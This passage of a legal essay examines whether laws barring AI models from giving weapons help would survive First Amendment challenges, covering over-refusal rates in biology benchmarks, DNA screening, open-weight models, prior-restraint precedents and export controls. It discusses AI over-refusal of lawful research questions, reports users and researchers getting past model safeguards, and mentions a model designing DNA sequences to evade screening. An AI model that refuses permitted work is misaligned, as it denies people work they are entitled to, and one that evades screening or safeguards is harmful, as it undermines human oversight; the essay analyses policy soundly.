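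The developer's argument therefore succeeds for the textbook explanation but is much weaker for tailored troubleshooting, where the user has access to all the published material and is still stuck.

### How often models refuse lawful questions

Even if the government proved the danger, it would have to show that the ban did not block much more speech than necessary. Published tests suggest that this would be difficult, at least in biology.

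In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models 141 research questions about protein design, some about ordinary human proteins and others about dangerous germs or toxins. On the same questions, one model refused 0.1% of the time and another 94.6%. The models that refused most were not the best at separating riskier questions from safer ones. Grok 4.20 was the best at this, but it ranked seventh in how often it refused.

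Other tests show how often particular systems block harmless material. In *BioFirewall* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess 76% of toxin sequences and about 7% of harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83% of the toxins but also 38% of the harmless sequences. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an early study of Anthropic's filters, found that they wrongly blocked 1.5% of basic chemistry questions and 26% of advanced ones, which are the kind an expert asks.

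Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows how a cautious company may respond to a risk it can't measure precisely. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. An update in August 2026 cut these diversions by about 85%, mainly for health and educational questions. But Fable 5 still did not handle virology, toxicology or molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists could not yet use it for their research.

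No law had required Anthropic to do this. A developer that faced a penalty for every dangerous answer would have an even stronger reason to block too much. Overblocking also does more harm when a model runs a long series of research steps because, as Weidener and colleagues point out, a single refusal can stop the entire project.

The output ban would similarly burden defenders against cyberattacks. A company testing its own network may need the same attack program that a criminal wants. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) uses the phrase "defenders window" for the limited period in which frontier AI can help secure important systems before powerful attack tools become widespread. If the ban blocked security teams as well as attackers, it would waste part of that period.

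These error rates can change. Anthropic found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions, and OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. A law that looked badly tailored in 2025 could become easier to defend as filters improve.

### A worked example

A filter can block a great many lawful questions even if it rarely makes mistakes. The following figures are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose people ask chatbots 10 million lawful biology questions a day, attackers ask 10 malicious ones, and a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of the lawful questions:

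10,000,000 × 0.005 = 50,000 lawful answers blocked each day

Even if the filter caught all 10 malicious questions, it would block 5,000 lawful questions for each malicious one. A filter with one-tenth the error rate would still block 500 for each.

The mistakes would also affect some users more than others. If virologists asked 100,000 of the lawful questions and received half of the wrongful refusals, the filter would refuse a quarter of those questions, while most other people would never notice it.

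Some attackers would get through anyway. If the filter catches 90% of malicious attempts and an attacker asks the same thing in ten ways, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. A developer could reduce that chance by suspending users who keep trying. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

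A court would look beyond the counts of 50,000 and 10, because one of those 10 people might be planning to kill thousands, while many of the 50,000 could rephrase their question or look in a book. The ban forbids only the listed help, and the wrongful refusals come from how developers comply with it. But courts consider that kind of side effect, as the Supreme Court did for booksellers in *Smith v. California*. The government would have to explain why a shorter list, or a filter that let verified researchers through, would not work nearly as well.

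### Screening DNA orders

A developer challenging the ban would argue that the government could prevent attacks in other ways. In a 2002 case about advertising by pharmacists, the Supreme Court said that regulating speech "must be a last—not first—resort". For biology, the most obvious alternative is to control materials. A person who knows how to make a virus from its genetic sequence still needs the DNA, and many laboratories order theirs from specialist companies.

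In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI asked Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, Quartz reports. Sellers would have to check each sequence, verify the buyer's identity and keep records. Many of the largest sellers already do this voluntarily. Opponents say that deciding which sequences are dangerous is subjective, and that the cost of screening could hurt smaller companies.

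Republican Senator Tom Cotton and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar had introduced a bill along these lines in February, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. California's legislature has passed its own version, AB 1864, according to Lehane. The California bill would require DNA sellers and makers of benchtop DNA synthesis machines to follow federal screening standards. In September 2026 it was on its way to Governor Newsom.

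Screening hardly affects speech, because it regulates the sale of a physical product. A government that banned chatbot answers before requiring screening would therefore find the ban harder to defend. The developer could cite the letter as evidence that even the companies that would have to screen thought this alternative was practical.

The government could reply that screening would miss attackers who don't need to order DNA, and that AI may help people evade it. *RSP Evaluations* summarises tests in which Claude Mythos Preview could design sequences that would evade screening or sequences that would assemble properly, but could not reliably design ones that would do both. Screening also would not stop cyberattacks, which need no special materials. The government would therefore have a better chance of showing that it needs a speech restriction for cyberattacks, but less chance of showing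 that every attack on its list threatens lives.

### Verified users and criminal penalties

Another alternative is to give certain answers only to verified people. Anthropic already has a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to Claude models with looser biology safeguards. If a private company can run such a program, a court may ask why the output ban has no exception for researchers. This access rule would in effect create that exception. It would still shut out some honest people, but it would block far fewer virologists than a ban on everyone.

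A government could also punish the people who misuse the answers. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), a case about a radio station that broadcast an illegally recorded phone call, the Supreme Court said that the normal way to deter a crime is to punish whoever commits it. Developing a biological weapon has been a federal crime since 1989, with a maximum sentence of life in prison, and after the anthrax attacks Congress made it easier to prosecute people for possessing dangerous agents. But the threat of prison won't deter someone willing to die in an attack, and a conviction comes too late for the victims. Many cybercriminals also live in countries that won't extradite them.

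The government's case is also harder to make because most leading AI companies already train their models to refuse help with weapons. In *Brown*, the Court noted that the video-game industry already had a rating system that kept most violent games from children, and said that filling the remaining "modest gap" was hardly a compelling interest. But a single careless AI company, unlike a single careless games shop, could cause a disaster. Three of the models that Weidener and colleagues tested failed to refuse even a set of questions that the researchers included because a model ought to refuse them.

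The government might argue that adding a ban to screening and prosecution would stop more attacks than screening and prosecution alone. Dissenting in the 2004 online pornography case, Justice Breyer similarly argued that the Court should compare filters alone with filters plus the law, since filtering software already existed. The majority disagreed because Congress could do more to encourage people to use filters. By the same reasoning, a court could count a DNA screening requirement as an alternative even though Congress has not yet passed one.

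### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes, make the government's case harder. If an attacker can download a model that gives the same help, an answer from a commercial chatbot adds little to the danger. And a law that can restrict chatbots but not downloaded models may suppress a lot of speech without preventing many attacks.

The size of the problem depends on how far open models trail the best models. According to AISI, they trailed by 6 to 10 months in cyber ability in 2025, and by less in early 2026. AISI cautioned that open models might not match the more recent jumps in ability. The essay *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* argues that, because of Chinese models, regulation would delay access to frontier abilities by less than a year.

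A delay can still be valuable, because fewer attacks will succeed if security teams have a year to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tools. A delay is less useful against biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute than a software repair. In either case, the government would have to admit that the law would only delay attackers, and show that the delay justified the burden on lawful users.

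The FRONTIER Act's definition tries to avoid this problem by ignoring help available only from other general-purpose models. A legislature may define its terms that way, but a court applying strict scrutiny would still ask what the law achieved in practice. The government could cite *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015), in which the Supreme Court upheld a rule that barred judicial candidates from personally asking for campaign money but let their committees ask. The Court said that a state need not address every part of a problem at once. But the government would find it much harder to justify a gap that lets nearly every determined attacker through.

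Extending the law to open-weight models would close part of the gap but make the fit worse. Because users can retrain a downloaded model, a developer could guarantee compliance with the output ban only by not publishing the weights. Withholding them would take the model away from everyone who uses it for ordinary purposes, to block a small fraction of its answers. It would also not remove the foreign models that people have already copied.

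### Wording that gives fair notice

Even a law with good evidence behind it could fail if developers cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it prohibits too much. These two problems pull against each other, as some possible wordings show:

| What the law forbids a model to give | Can a developer tell what to block? | Lawful speech it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous biological information" | No, because people disagree about what is dangerous | Much of a microbiology course |
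| "Information about a listed pathogen" | Yes, if the list is official | Medical advice, history, vaccine research |
| "Weapons help that is not publicly available" | Only partly, because nobody can check everything in print | Original research |
| "A method for producing a listed pathogen or making it more harmful" | Mostly | Some vaccine and defensive research |
| "Code that breaks into a computer without the owner's permission" | Not always, because the developer may not know who owns the computer | Some authorised security testing |

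An official list removes most of the vagueness. The federal government already keeps a list of "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under strict rules. Weidener and colleagues used that list to sort their questions, and a developer could do the same. But many questions about select agents are harmless or useful. Weidener and colleagues, for example, asked for a protein that would bind to a bacterial toxin, which is how some antidotes work. A ban on discussing anything on the list would therefore be badly overbroad, even though it would be clear.

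Adding the forbidden task to the list narrows the law considerably. The textbook explanation would then be lawful, because it describes how a pathogen harms the body rather than how to produce it. Helping someone fix a failed production step would still be banned. The law in *Humanitarian Law Project* survived a vagueness challenge partly because it defined its terms and required knowledge. The output ban could easily include similar definitions, but a knowledge requirement would exempt most developers.

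The law would also have to define a refusal. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models sometimes hedged and then partly answered the riskiest questions. A developer needs to know whether it has broken the law if its model warns the user and then gives half of a method. The phrase "reliably refuses" in the release approval law is unclear in the same way. An agency could fix this by publishing a test and the score a model must reach, though it would have to keep the actual questions secret so that developers could not train for them.

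A carefully worded law covering a short list of production methods would probably survive an overbreadth challenge, because the government would have a strong reason to block most of the answers it covered. The law would still block answers that some vaccine researchers need, because, as Anthropic points out, making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. Congress could exempt people whose laboratories have already registered with the government to hold that pathogen, so that a graduate student in such a laboratory could get answers without qualifying for a separate licence.

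## The H-bomb case and bans imposed before publication

Even a short, clear list of the kinds of weapons help that AI models may not give could be unconstitutional if the government enforces it through a prior restraint, which blocks speech before it occurs. American courts almost never let the government restrain a publication this way, but in 1979 a federal judge blocked a magazine article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A government defending a law on AI models would probably cite that decision, because no other American case deals so directly with information that might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.

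### Why courts distrust bans in advance

In 1927 Jay Near and a partner started *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis newspaper that accused the mayor, the police chief and other officials of letting gangsters run the city. Many of its articles were viciously antisemitic. A Minnesota law let judges close any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and after nine issues a judge closed Near's. He could be punished for contempt of court if he published anything similar again.

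In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four. Chief Justice Hughes drew on the English jurist William Blackstone, who defined freedom of the press as freedom from restraint before publication, not from punishment afterwards. Many American founders shared Blackstone's opposition to prior restraint, according to Teaching American History's *Near v. Minnesota*. The officials Near had accused could still sue him for libel.

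The four dissenters thought Minnesota had not imposed a prior restraint, because no official read the newspaper before it came out. Hughes replied that closing a newspaper for what it had already printed, and threatening to punish its owner if he printed more, was effectively censorship.

Hughes allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, a government might stop a newspaper from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops" (quoted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)*).

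Courts distrust prior restraints for practical as well as historical reasons. A censor only has to guess what harm unpublished words might do, while a prosecutor has to persuade a jury that published words broke the law. If the public never sees the censored words, it cannot judge whether the censor's guess was reasonable.

People who disobey a court order also usually lose the right to argue that it was unconstitutional. In 1963 Martin Luther King Jr. and other civil rights leaders marched in Birmingham, Alabama, on Easter weekend although a judge had forbidden it. Four years later the Supreme Court upheld their contempt convictions without deciding whether the judge's order had violated the First Amendment. But in 1969 the Court reversed Fred Shuttlesworth's conviction for marching that same weekend without a city permit, because the permit law gave officials too much discretion. An AI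 developer could release a model without a licence and challenge the licensing law if prosecuted, though few companies would take that risk. If a judge ordered the developer not to release the model, it would have to obey until a court lifted the order.

### The Pentagon Papers

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing extracts from a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. Daniel Ellsberg, a former analyst on the project, had copied it. The Nixon administration persuaded a court to stop the *Times* and tried to stop the *Washington Post* too. The Supreme Court ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, 17 days after the first article.

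In *New York Times v. United States*, the Court held in a three-paragraph unsigned opinion that the government had not overcome the heavy presumption that any prior restraint is unconstitutional. Each of the nine justices also wrote his own opinion. Justice Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the country, but he could not say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Only Justice White joined his opinion, but lawyers have used that phrase as a test ever since.

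Most technical information about weapons would fail Stewart's test. A model might explain how to fix a failed step in producing a pathogen. If someone then used the pathogen, the damage would be irreparable. But it would not be direct, because someone would have to choose to attack, or immediate, because the work could take months. Nor would it be certain. A program for attacking computers could do immediate damage, but most intrusions don't damage the nation irreparably.

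White added that Congress had never authorized the courts to stop newspapers from printing such material, though he thought the government might be able to prosecute them afterwards. In the hydrogen bomb case, a statute did authorize an injunction.

### Howard Morland's article

*The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article about nuclear secrecy. Morland had no security clearance. He worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading encyclopedias and other published work, touring weapons plants and interviewing people in the industry. He wanted to show that the government's secrecy did not protect anyone.

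Judge Robert Warren recounts in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy of the article in February 1979 and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts so that the magazine could publish the rest. The magazine said it would print the article unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the next day.

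The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified them. The Act goes much further than ordinary classification rules, which mainly protect the government's own documents and bind people who have agreed to keep its secrets. Lawyers call information covered by the Act "born secret". If a physicist who has never worked for the government thinks of a new bomb design, the design is secret from that moment.

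The act makes it a crime to disclose this information with reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States or give a foreign country an advantage. It also lets the government ask a judge to stop a disclosure before it happens.

The magazine argued that any diligent person could find all the information in its article. The government said that some of it had never appeared in print, and that combining scattered facts could create a danger that the facts did not pose separately. The experts disagreed. *The United States vs. The Progressive* quotes an affidavit in which one expert says that students could find the subject of a censored passage in every textbook on thermodynamics or statistical mechanics. Another expert says that the article would save a country seeking the bomb substantial time and money.

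Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, supported the government. According to Morland in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*, the magazine's star witness was Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory in California.

### Judge Warren's reasons

On March 26, 1979, Warren ruled for the government. He concluded that the article contained ideas vital to a hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. Even where the facts were public, he thought, Morland had needed skill to recognize which ones mattered and to ask the right questions. He gave the example of the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first atomic explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, something most people who saw the photograph could not have done.

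Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive lines of research. He did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, since building one takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. Only five countries had the bomb 26 years after the first American test. He noted that in the 1930s a team of French physicists working on chain reactions had overlooked an idea that later seemed elementary, and for about a year no other nuclear physicist noticed. He thought that if a published article supplied an idea like that, the rest might follow easily.

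He also weighed the harm each possible mistake could do. Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously violate its rights, but a later court could correct that mistake, while wrongly letting it publish might help bring about a nuclear war. He saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He therefore compared the article to a report of troop movements in wartime and held that it fell within the exception in *Near*.

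The judge was reluctant to issue an order and first offered the two sides mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two journalists and a lawyer. The mediation never took place, and he issued a preliminary injunction the same day.

Warren thought the case passed Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case, but his reasons don't support that very well. Stewart had asked whether publication would "surely" cause immediate damage. Warren found that it would, by speeding up other countries' work on the bomb. Yet elsewhere he wrote only that the article "could" help a country move faster, and in his legal conclusions he referred to a "likelihood" of immediate injury. He observed that a modern nuclear war could start without warning, but that has little to do with how soon another country could build a hydrogen bomb. His argument about the consequences of a mistake is more persuasive,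 but it amounts to a different test, under which a judge could stop a publication because of a small risk if the possible disaster were large enough.

### How the case collapsed

The injunction also stopped the magazine from discussing the article's contents. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, told MPR (1979), a public radio network in Minnesota, that this made it hard to explain the case to the public. He said the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter, Joe Manning, into public libraries.

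In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found government reports about hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a public library at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs. The government said officials had declassified the reports by mistake, and in June Warren refused to lift the injunction.

Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer in California who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, then wrote his own account of the bomb in a letter to a senator and sent copies to several newspapers. The government got a court order to stop a student newspaper in Berkeley from printing it. But on September 16 another paper, the *Madison Press Connection*, published the letter, and the next day the government said it would drop its case against *The Progressive*. The magazine printed Morland's article in November.

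The lawsuit may have made the information easier to find. Hansen wrote his letter because of the case, and the government had more or less confirmed by suing that Morland was right about something important. A law requiring AI models to refuse requests would pose less of this risk if it covered a broad category of help, because it would not single out one passage as accurate. A very specific list of banned information could show attackers what to look for.

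### How much the case helps a government

The decision in *The Progressive*'s case is a weak precedent. Warren was a trial judge, so no other court has to follow his decision, and he issued a preliminary injunction without a full trial. An appeals court heard arguments in September 1979, but the government dropped the case before that court ruled.

The Atomic Energy Act authorized the injunction. Warren called the statute a "most vital difference" between his case and the Pentagon Papers case, though he said he would have stopped the article even without one. Biology has no similar law. Section 842(p), the federal ban on teaching people to make weapons, covers biological weapons but requires proof of what the speaker intended or knew.

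Congress could try to write a born-secret law for biology. It would apply to a method that a model had worked out by itself, as the Atomic Energy Act applies to the physicist at home. It might also be easier to enforce than Section 842(p), because a developer that had found dangerous answers in its own tests might have "reason to believe" that someone would misuse them. But detailed knowledge of hydrogen bombs has very few civilian uses, while doctors, vaccine makers and farmers need to know how pathogens grow and spread. A law that made all data on pathogens secret would almost certainly be overbroad. One limited to methods of making a listed pathogen more dangerous would be more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

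Warren had also read the article he blocked. To uphold the output ban, a judge would have to approve suppressing answers that don't exist yet, including many lawful ones.

The case is more useful to a government for its reasoning about public information. Developers argue that their models only repeat what people can find elsewhere. Warren reasoned that choosing and combining public facts takes expertise, and that someone who does this for a weapons builder gives real help. That reasoning applies well to tailored troubleshooting, but not to a textbook explanation of a disease, whose author has already selected and explained the facts for any student to read. His argument about the consequences of a mistaken ruling applies to a biological weapon that could cause a pandemic, but hardly to an ordinary attack program.

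The Federation of American Scientists, which then included half of America's Nobel laureates, told Warren that genetic engineering, too, might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody ought to publish, while raising policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. It urged the two sides to settle such conflicts out of court.

### The bird-flu papers

Much the same conflict arose in biology in 2011, when two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, reported that they had made the H5N1 bird-flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets. Flu affects ferrets much as it affects people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The US National Institutes of Health had helped to fund both projects.

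The teams submitted papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government passed the recommendation on to the scientists and editors as a request. The panel had no power to order anything, and the government did not ask a court to stop the papers.

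The editors held the papers back while they considered it. They wanted a system for giving the full details to scientists who needed them, but nobody could set one up quickly. In March 2012 the panel reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

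No court ruled on the dispute, so it set no legal precedent. But the government delayed two papers for several months just by asking, and the dispute shows that experts can change their minds about whether information is too dangerous to publish. If a judge had ordered the journals to cut the papers in December, the journals would have needed another ruling to print what the panel itself approved in March.

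The plan to share the details only with selected scientists resembled the access rule. The plan failed largely because of practical problems, such as deciding who qualified and how to send them the material securely. An AI company with a verification program has already solved some of these problems.

### Whether an output ban is a prior restraint

*Alexander v. United States* (1993) makes it difficult for a developer to challenge the output ban as a prior restraint. That classification would help the developer, because the government would then face an even heavier burden than strict scrutiny usually imposes.

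Ferris Alexander owned a chain of adult bookshops and cinemas in Minnesota. A jury convicted him of racketeering based on the sale of seven obscene magazines and videotapes. The government then took his businesses and nearly $9 million, and destroyed his stock, most of which no court had found obscene. Alexander argued that this was a prior restraint on everything he might have sold. The Supreme Court disagreed, because he could open a new bookshop the next day without asking anyone's permission. It limited the term "prior restraint" to orders that forbid speech in advance, and treated the loss of his shops as punishment for past crimes.

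The output ban would also let a developer release its model without permission. The state would act only after the model had given a forbidden answer, and the developer could then argue that the answer was lawful. Under *Alexander*, a sanction imposed at that stage is a penalty rather than a prior restraint, however large it is.

The developer would reply that the ban in effect forces it to install a filter, and that a filter stops answers before anyone reads them. A federal trial court in Pennsylvania accepted a similar argument in 2004. A state law let the attorney general obtain orders requiring internet providers to block websites that showed child sexual abuse. Because the providers could not block those sites precisely, they blocked more than a million innocent sites along with fewer than 400 targeted ones. The court struck down the law, partly because it was a prior restraint that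 gave the websites' owners no chance to be heard.

That decision somewhat helps a developer because it concerned a private company's filter. But that filter carried out an official order about particular websites. Under the output ban, the company would decide for itself what to block, much like the Los Angeles booksellers in *Smith v. California*. The Supreme Court worried that those booksellers would censor themselves, but it did not treat the ordinance as a prior restraint. Overblocking would therefore count against the output ban mainly as evidence that the ban is poorly tailored.

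The answer could depend on how officials enforce the ban. If an agency sent developers a list of questions that their models must not answer, it would be acting much as Pennsylvania did. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would allow emergency orders to restrict a model, and such an order would be even closer to a classic prior restraint. Courts are more willing to accept an injunction after a trial has shown that particular speech is unprotected, but an emergency order would come before any trial.

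The duty of care also imposes penalties after the fact, so *Alexander* applies to it. Whether the access rule is a prior restraint may depend on who checks the researcher. A check by the developer is a private decision, even though the law requires it. But if an agency issues the licences, the researcher needs an official's permission before she can receive an answer, and a court might well treat that as a prior restraint on her.

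### Whether release approval is a prior restraint

Release approval looks much more like the licensing that Blackstone condemned, because a developer needs an agency's permission before releasing a model. An article carried by the AI policy group Encode raises this objection to an approval system the White House was considering in 2026. In it, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government could probably test some kinds of safety without affecting speech, but that its testing might at some point affect speech.

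Supporters of approval compare AI models to medicines. In the same article, White House adviser Kevin Hassett says that developers should release risky models only after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug". Rejecting a drug is not generally seen as censorship, because the Food and Drug Administration tests the drug's effects on the body. An agency deciding whether to approve an AI model would be testing the information it gives people.

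A film censor watches the film that the public will see, but the agency could only sample a model's answers and predict the rest. This makes the licensing of printers in 17th-century England a closer comparison, because the state there controlled who could print as well as what they printed. The restraint would also be broader than Warren's, which blocked only the technical parts of one article. An agency that rejected a model would block all of its answers, including recipes and tax advice.

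A 1980 Supreme Court decision suggests that courts would object to this. Texas let judges bar a cinema from showing future films because it had shown obscene ones. The Court rejected the law because it could stop films that no one had yet found obscene. A state could answer that the cinema's next film might be different, while a model that gave weapons help in a test will probably give it again.

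The government's best reply is that it is licensing a machine. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court noted that even a newspaper needs a building permit for its offices. Such permits have no close connection with expression, and officials can rarely use them to censor. If the agency examined only whether a developer had protected its model weights from thieves, its approval would resemble a building permit. But the model law makes approval depend on what a model refuses to answer, which connects it directly with expression. If courts accept that a model's answers are speech, they will probably treat release approval as a prior restraint.

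### Deadlines, judges and written standards

A licensing law for speech can be constitutional, but only if it meets strict procedural rules. Many of these rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which the judges in Bernstein's encryption case used to strike down the export licence requirement for his software.

Ronald Freedman showed a film in Baltimore without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the film was harmless and that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court still reversed his conviction, because a cinema owner who disagreed with the board had to start a court case and could wait months for a decision, which would deter many from trying. The Court also said that a censor's job is to censor, so a board may give less weight to free speech than a judge would.

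*Lakewood* added limits on official discretion. The city of Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get a permit from the mayor before putting vending boxes on the sidewalk. The mayor could refuse for almost any reason, or attach any conditions he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer*, a Cleveland newspaper, sued without applying for a permit. The Court let it challenge the whole law and ruled for it 4–3. A newspaper that depended on the mayor's goodwill might avoid criticizing him, and it would be hard to prove that he had refused a permit for political reasons. An AI company that needed approval for every new model would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with officials.

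| Requirement | What a release approval law could include |
|---|---|
| Only a short delay | A fixed deadline, after which the developer may release the model |
| A prompt decision by a judge | A fast court procedure for models that the agency wants to block |
| The burden on the government | A duty on the agency to go to court and prove that the model gives forbidden help |
| Limits on discretion | Published tests and passing scores, with written reasons for each refusal |

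The Court has relaxed some of these rules for licences that do not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a group that wanted to hold rallies for legalizing marijuana challenged the city's permit system for large events in parks. The Court unanimously upheld the system without requiring the *Freedman* safeguards, because officials considered matters such as damage and crowding rather than what anyone would say. But it still required standards clear enough for a court to review officials' decisions. A licensing system based on what models refuse would have to meet the stricter rules, since officials would examine what a model says.

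### The MONITOR Act's approval scheme

Hashim and colleagues say Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a "full-on licensing regime" and in effect formalize the Trump administration's existing approach.

A prompt decision is the hardest requirement for such a scheme to meet. Maryland's censors could watch a film in two hours, but a serious test of an AI model takes much longer. The laboratory trial with novices took eight weeks, though automated tests that the agency had prepared in advance could take days. A court might accept a longer delay than it would for a film, given the danger, but an approval process with no deadline would probably fail. The act would also have to say whether a developer needs fresh approval for each update to a model, since frequent updates could leave the developer waiting almost continuously even if each review were short.

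The act would make a developer wait for approval, but under *Freedman* the government should have to go to court to block a model. Congress could reconcile the two by making approval automatic after a set period unless the regulator asked a judge to intervene. The judge could then keep the model off the market briefly while hearing evidence, some of it in private. Warren's experience suggests this would be difficult, because he had to choose between eminent physicists who disagreed. But the judge in an AI case could at least look at repeatable test results.

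*Lakewood* would apply to the regulator's standard. If officials could reject any model they considered too dangerous, they would have nearly as much discretion as Lakewood's mayor, whereas a published score on a defined test would limit them. The standard would also have to bind the independent organizations that do the testing under the act. Otherwise, two developers with similar models might get different results. Companies and their customers have their own reasons to want clear rules. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, senators urge the administration to work with Congress on a public framework with clear standards, because the existing review is voluntary and leaves many questions open.

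The government would also have to show that requiring approval before release addresses the danger. In the article Encode carried, Helen Toner of Georgetown University says many of the most worrying risks come from models that companies use internally. A barrier to release would not reduce those risks, and it would make outside experts wait longer to examine the model. Toner's point matters less for help with weapons, because an attacker outside the company normally needs the model to be public.

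The regulator might also reject a model for several reasons, such as poor protection of its weights, a tendency to evade control and answers that help users troubleshoot weapons. Only the last clearly involves speech. If the regulator had to state each reason separately in writing, a court could strike down a rejection based on the model's answers and still uphold one based on its security.

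## Export controls and official requests to hold models back

Congress has not passed the MONITOR Act, but federal officials have already kept AI models from the public. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models, and the company shut them off worldwide. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the White House's request. Officials did not formally order either company to make its models refuse anything, but Anthropic was able to restore access to its models partly by making one of them refuse more requests.

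### How export law reaches information

Most export controls apply to goods such as advanced chips and aircraft parts. But the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, also cover software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Emailing a machine's blueprint to a factory abroad can require a licence, just as shipping the machine can.

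Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export. Lawyers call this a deemed export. If a company shows controlled drawings to an Indian engineer who is in Texas on a work visa, the law treats the drawings as exported to India. Permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The export regulations exclude published information. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* lists material in public libraries, on open websites and in subscriptions that anyone may buy, as long as readers are free to pass it on. It also covers papers that scientists submit to journals. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* separately excludes printed books, fundamental research and university courses, so a microbiology professor can teach foreign students without a licence. The regulations still control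 two kinds of published material: some encryption software, and online files that a machine can use directly to make a gun, such as those Defense Distributed publishes.

BIS usually changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can also privately send one company an "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying particular customers in China.

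The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes the regulations, exempts the department's decisions from most of the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies in court. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or plainly exceeds the department's powers.

### Early challenges to export controls on information

In the 1970s the State Department's arms export rules covered information about cryptography, a subject on which mathematicians outside government had begun to publish research. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser that the rules were unconstitutional to the extent that they required private researchers to get a licence before disclosing their own ideas. The office objected that the rules gave officials too little guidance and gave researchers no prompt way to get a court to review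 a decision. It thought a narrower licensing system with proper safeguards might be lawful.

The same year, the Ninth Circuit decided *United States v. Edler Industries*. A jury had convicted Edler, a California company, of sharing rocket-part manufacturing know-how with French firms without a licence. The court worried that a broad reading of the arms export law could seriously impede scientific research and publishing, so it read the law narrowly. Under that reading, the law covered only information that related significantly and directly to a specific item on the government's arms list. If the information also had civilian uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a prohibited use. The court held that the law, read this way, was constitutional, and ordered a new trial.

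The government did better in *Karn v. Department of State* (1996). Philip Karn, an engineer, asked whether he could export a textbook on cryptography that contained printed source code. The State Department said it had no jurisdiction over the book, but it classed a floppy disk with the same code as a munition. A federal trial judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech and upheld the restriction under intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that the government restricted the code to keep foreigners from encrypting messages that American spies needed to read, not because of the ideas it expressed. The government changed its encryption rules during Karn's appeal, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding the constitutional question.

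An AI developer would prefer *Edler*, because a general-purpose model does not relate directly to any particular weapon and its developer seldom knows what a user intends. The government would prefer *Karn*, because the judge there accepted a restriction on a working tool even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type in the code.

### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

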